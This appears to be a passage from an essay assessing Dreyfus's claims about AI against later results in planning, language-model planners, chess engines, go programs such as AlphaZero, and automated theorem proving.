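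Heuristics that ignore deletions still fail when the deletions matter. In the competition's Spanner domain, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once. A planner that ignores deletions treats each spanner as reusable, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts. The agent can then leave behind spanners that it will need and cannot go back for. With FF's heuristic, the Python planner solved 30 of the 90 Spanner problems, as many as with no heuristic.

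In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. Almost all experts believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly. Exponential growth therefore remains, as Dreyfus said it would, and a good heuristic avoids it only on some problems. But the limit applies to people as well as computers, because it comes from the problems themselves.

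Planners of this family have had practical uses. Enemy soldiers in the 2005 computer game *F.E.A.R.* chose their actions with a planner modelled on STRIPS, as the game's programmer Jeff Orkin explained in 2006. But a person normally had to describe the actions, and so decide beforehand what could affect the outcome. If nobody has included the racehorse's allergy to goldenrod, the planner can't take it into account, whatever heuristic it uses. The success of planners like FF did not refute this part of the structuring claim.

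### Language models

For several years, researchers have been testing whether language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, can take over more of the work of planning. The models might write the heuristic, find the plan or write the description. Early studies found that they could not reliably find plans even for simple problems, but newer models do much better.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write heuristics in Python. They gave each model the formal description of a domain, two sample problems, heuristics for two other domains and a list of common mistakes. They asked 25 times per domain and kept the heuristic that did best on a set of training problems. An ordinary search program then used it on new and usually much larger problems. In block stacking, the largest training problem had 29 blocks. A bad heuristic could slow the search but could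 not produce an invalid plan.

Heuristics written by the language model DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of the 720 test problems. The best standard heuristic in Fast Downward solved 324, even though Fast Downward is a much faster program, and the strongest method for learning heuristics solved 371. Generating all the DeepSeek R1 heuristics cost about six dollars.

DeepSeek R1 solved 70 of the 90 Spanner problems. Its heuristic assigned a different spanner to each nut and added a large penalty if there were too few, so it captured what FF's heuristic misses. In Floortile, another of the domains, it solved only 4 problems, while FF's solved 10. Still, in Spanner the model seems to have picked out an essential feature of the problem. The ordinary English names in the description may have helped.

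In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, the same researchers, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), tested how much names matter when a model has to find the plan itself. They created 360 new problems in the same eight domains, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with a separate program. For comparison, they ran three classical planners: LAMA, a common benchmark, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. They then repeated the test with all names of actions, objects and relations replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

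| Model or planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Disguising the names hurt every model that could solve any of the problems, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 problems. Recognising the disguised domains cannot account for most of its success. Its printed reasoning shows that it often recognised four of them from their structure, including block stacking, and its training may have included similar problems. But it never recognised the other four, and there it lost only 7 of the 141 problems it had solved with ordinary names.

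GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps, so these were not small problems. But Gemini solved far fewer problems than Scorpion Maidu in some domains, such as Rovers (16 against 31). The models also used far more computing power than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds. And the models are not guaranteed to find a plan, let alone the shortest one.

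Language models are very different from GPS, so their success does little to vindicate it, but it does count against the structuring claim. In block stacking, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. It came up with the kind of ordering that Korf said a person could give GPS.

Writing the problem description is the part closest to what Dreyfus had in mind, and the evidence on it is weaker. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 models on translating English instructions into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. Most could write a problem file with correct syntax, but the best, LLaMA 3.1 405B, produced one equivalent to the reference version only about 32% of the time. That model dates from 2024, before the big improvement in planning, so the figure is probably out of date. The instructions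 also told the models which objects and actions to include, so even a perfect score would leave part of Dreyfus's question open.

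## Did search master chess, go and mathematical proof?

Planning programs compete mostly with one another, but chess and go programs can play the best people in the world. Dreyfus put both games in his complex formal class, along with proof in undecidable mathematics. In the 1965 paper he wrote that chess and go call for "global intuition and detailed counting out", and proof for "intuition and calculation". He thought a digital computer could do the counting and the calculation but not the intuition.

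### Chess programs up to 1972

The chess programs Dreyfus reviewed in 1965 gave him little reason to expect more. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement since then seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full-sized board. In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's own program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

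Dreyfus thought people play better than programs because they can zero in on the part of the board that matters before working through possible moves. He cited tests by the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot, who showed players a position for three to seven seconds, then asked them to reproduce it. Grandmasters did so perfectly, and weaker players did noticeably worse. Dreyfus concluded that masters see a position as an organised pattern, in which cues from all over the board make one area look promising or dangerous. No program of the time did anything similar.

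In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program, MacHack, and MacHack won easily. Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess had described earlier programs, but it was harder for him to answer Papert's question of whether MacHack was a "significant development" of the kind he had said must wait for a new type of computer. If it wasn't, because it couldn't beat a champion, then Dreyfus was only denying that machines would be superhuman. If it was, then he had misplaced the limit of what existing computers could do, and he had used the same kind of evidence to set their limits in every other area.

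In his 1972 book, Dreyfus raised the standard to master-level play. He had complained in 1965 that every known heuristic either threw out "some possibly good moves" or risked exponential growth. He now wrote that "no master-level heuristics" had been found, and that the existing ones missed moves a master would find. MacHack, he said, was at best a class C amateur. It had lost every tournament game in the previous two years and seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", which was "just what one would expect" given the limitations of digital computers. This last remark seems to go beyond describing the state of the art.

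He also compared the 26,000 alternatives MacHack considered in one difficult position with the 100 or 200 that a person considers. MacHack found an excellent move, but the difference suggested to Dreyfus that people do something other than consider alternatives. The comparison is good evidence about people, but it shows much less about how well a machine could play by considering more alternatives. MacHack took fifteen minutes, which is only about 29 alternatives a second.

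### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The win came almost thirty years after Simon's deadline for a computer champion. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built the machine, reported in *Deep Blue* that it had 480 chips designed for chess and examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. That is more than four million times MacHack's rate in the position Dreyfus described. Papert had asked in 1968 what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

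With 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> ways to play the next twelve moves (counting both players' moves), and Deep Blue would have needed more than 130 years to examine them all. It reduced the work with alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the decision. Suppose the program has found that move A leads to an even game, and then finds that one reply to move B wins the program's queen for nothing. It can drop B without examining the other replies, because B is already worse than A.

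If the program examines the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning reduces the twelve-move search to about 1.5 billion positions, which Deep Blue could search in twelve seconds. The growth is still exponential, but each further move multiplies the work by about five and a half on average instead of 30. Pruning also never discards a move that a full search to the same depth would have chosen. Dreyfus had described a choice between missing good moves and facing too many possibilities to search, and he underestimated how much searching a program could skip without missing anything.

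At the end of each line, Deep Blue scored the position by adding up values for about 8,000 features, such as king safety and rook placement. The team wrote these features by hand and adjusted their weights with help from grandmasters. Dreyfus had argued that any good definition of danger to a piece would be circular, and had quoted Newell, Shaw and Simon's admission that their program evaluated exchanges while ignoring pins. But a program that searches deeply can play out the captures and check whether it loses the piece, so it doesn't need a perfect definition of danger.

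People also supplied Deep Blue with openings. In the sixth game it sacrificed a knight on its eighth move, and Kasparov resigned eleven moves later. The sacrifice came from its stored library of openings. Miguel Illescas, one of the team's grandmasters, later said the team had added the move that morning.

### Did Deep Blue refute Dreyfus?

Dreyfus had nearly ignored chess machines in the years before the match. His new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), a new edition of his book, discusses chess mainly as an example of human skill. He wrote that a beginner follows rules about material and control of the centre, while for a grandmaster the right move "just pops into his or her head" and is then checked. He did not assess the machines of the day there, though Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988.

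After Kasparov's defeat, Dreyfus debated its importance with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dreyfus argued that chess is a formal game, separate from everyday life, so a machine could win by brute force without coming any closer to ordinary human intelligence. He may have been right about ordinary intelligence, but he had always known that chess was formal and had still put it among the tasks that digital computers could do "to only a small extent".

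Dreyfus's best defence is that he had sometimes said his objection to chess programs was only practical. On that reading, Deep Blue refuted his estimate of how far "counting out" (searching through possible moves) could go, but not his account of human thought. The match even supports that account. In three minutes Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions. Kasparov can't have examined more than a few hundred, yet he won one game and drew three, so he was not just doing the same search more slowly.

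Still, the search claim was about how well machines would play, so the estimate was what mattered. In a footnote to the 1965 paper, Dreyfus had observed that programs without heuristics did at least as well as programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two, including in chess. The leading chess programmers came to a similar view in the 1970s, when they stopped trying to select a few plausible moves and searched all of them. But Dreyfus seems not to have asked how well brute-force search would do on faster machines.

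### Go, and learning where to look

Go was a better test of his view, because Deep Blue's approach does not work there. A typical position has about 250 legal moves. Even with ideal pruning, looking twelve moves ahead would have taken Deep Blue about six weeks. Scoring a position is also harder, because all the stones are alike and nobody has found a simple way to calculate who is winning. The best go programs remained well below the top professionals until 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

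AlphaGo used two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Silver and colleagues trained the first on 30 million positions from games between strong players (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). It learned to predict the player's next move correctly 57% of the time. The second estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo's search concentrated on moves that the first network rated as likely and used the second to help evaluate the resulting positions.

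AlphaZero (2018) dispensed with human games. It started with only the rules and a network with random settings, and improved by playing against itself:

1. The network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability of being the best. It also predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. A search tries out lines of play, 800 for each move during training. It starts with moves that the network favours and shifts towards those that turn out well.
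3. The program plays a move, usually one that the search tried often, and continues until the game is over.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its predictions come closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides the next games.

At each point in the search, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

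where Q is the average result predicted for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all moves together. (The real formula also has a factor that controls how much the program explores.)

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1. After 90 tries of A and 10 of B, the average result is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. The formula gives about 0.17 for A and 0.39 for B, so the search tries B next. If B keeps doing well, it will overtake A in number of tries, and training will then raise the network's probability for B in similar positions. In Dreyfus's terms, the program zeroes in, counts out, and uses those results to zero in better the next time.

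In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, while examining a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish.

| Player | Positions examined |
|---|---|
| Person, according to Dreyfus | 100 to 200 per move |
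| MacHack, in one difficult position | 29 per second |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million per second |
| Stockfish, against AlphaZero | 60 million per second |
| AlphaZero | 60,000 per second |

AlphaZero used far more computation per position than Stockfish, so it was not a thousand times more efficient. It still examined many more positions than a person does.

### Who was right about zeroing in?

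A defender of Dreyfus can take AlphaZero as a vindication. Dreyfus said that skilled play needs global intuition as well as counting out, and the program that mastered go had something that works like intuition. Silver and colleagues (2017) rated AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that taught itself, at 5,185. Its network alone, without search, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version that had beaten the European champion. The network and the search both contributed a great deal, which fits Dreyfus's description of the task.

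Dreyfus said that chess and go programs lacked intuition and would go on lacking it until somebody built a different kind of computer. His diagnosis of what was missing was reasonable, but he was wrong that digital computers could not supply it, since AlphaZero ran on digital hardware. In chess, a program could beat the champion without any learned intuition, as Deep Blue had already done.

By 1992 Dreyfus's position had changed. He now directed his criticism at programs that represent the world with symbols and rules, and accepted that a digital computer simulating a neural network was not such a program. He discussed a backgammon program that had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. In a note he sketched how a chess program might learn similarly. It would be rewarded only at the end of the game, and would gradually learn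 a value for each position and a move that achieves it. AlphaZero's network later learned much the same two things. Dreyfus called such learning "a small step in the right direction", but thought substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Dreyfus also asked whether a network that had learned chess would have found features that masters think about, such as an unbalanced pawn structure. If it had, he thought, it would have discovered the theory of chess that programmers had long been looking for. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many human concepts, including material advantage and threats of checkmate, can be read from the network's internal activity, although nobody had given it these concepts. This finding counts against the structuring claim, at least for games, where the rules fix the possible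 moves and define success.

Go still supports one of Dreyfus's claims, that there will always be games people can win and machines cannot. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a go program built on AlphaZero's methods. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, often by getting it to surround a group of stones while its own surrounding stones were in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. KataGo had missed a threat that a person would see at a glance, the sort of failure Dreyfus expected. This is weak evidence for his claim about search, though, because KataGo beats professionals who play normally.

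### Chess without search

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that can zero in could play without counting out at all. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, then trained a network to reproduce the estimates. To play, the program chose the legal move the network rated highest. It never worked through a sequence of moves and replies, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

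This looks much like a grandmaster seeing the right move without calculating. However, the network had learned from Stockfish's estimates, which came from search and therefore from a great deal of counting out. The network also tended to play without making progress in won positions, and the experimenters let Stockfish finish some of those games.

A network may also do some counting out internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search turned off. They reported that in some tactical positions the network represented moves it would play later in the line, and that disrupting this information made its choice of first move worse. Dreyfus had asked why a player who could count unconsciously would ever switch to doing so consciously. One possible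 answer is that, as in Leela, the internal look-ahead is quick but limited, and an explicit search can go deeper and correct it.

### Proof

GPS started with proofs in logic, and Dreyfus saw one of the most striking failures in automated proof. He wrote in 1972 that "no further progress in purely mechanical mathematics" had followed Gelernter's geometry program. Conventional search eventually produced new mathematics. In 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, after a search of about eight days. But the problem suited search unusually well, because its statement and the rules for manipulating it were very simple.

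AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics in general. It works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The "position" is what remains to be proved, and a "move" is a command that changes it. To prove that n² + n is always even, for instance, one command might split the problem into the cases where n is even and where n is odd, and the program has to prove both. A network suggests commands and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a search tries the commands out. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes training AlphaProof on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. Each proof that Lean accepted became training material.

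AlphaProof closely resembles GPS in that both apply operators to reduce a goal to smaller goals. But GPS chose its operators from a table that people had filled in, while AlphaProof learned which ones to try. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations on the problem and trained on those first.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved completely. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

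A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the students' time limit. These results are less clearly successes for search. Google said its model explored several lines of thought in parallel, which is at least a loose form of search, but OpenAI gave too little detail to tell whether its model searched.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Simon had predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1967, so his date was wrong by decades. The delay doesn't support Dreyfus's position, because he had said that significant progress on such tasks would have to wait for a different kind of machine. A finished proof doesn't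 show how much explicit search went into finding it, so this one is much better evidence against Dreyfus's claim about digital computers than for the power of search.
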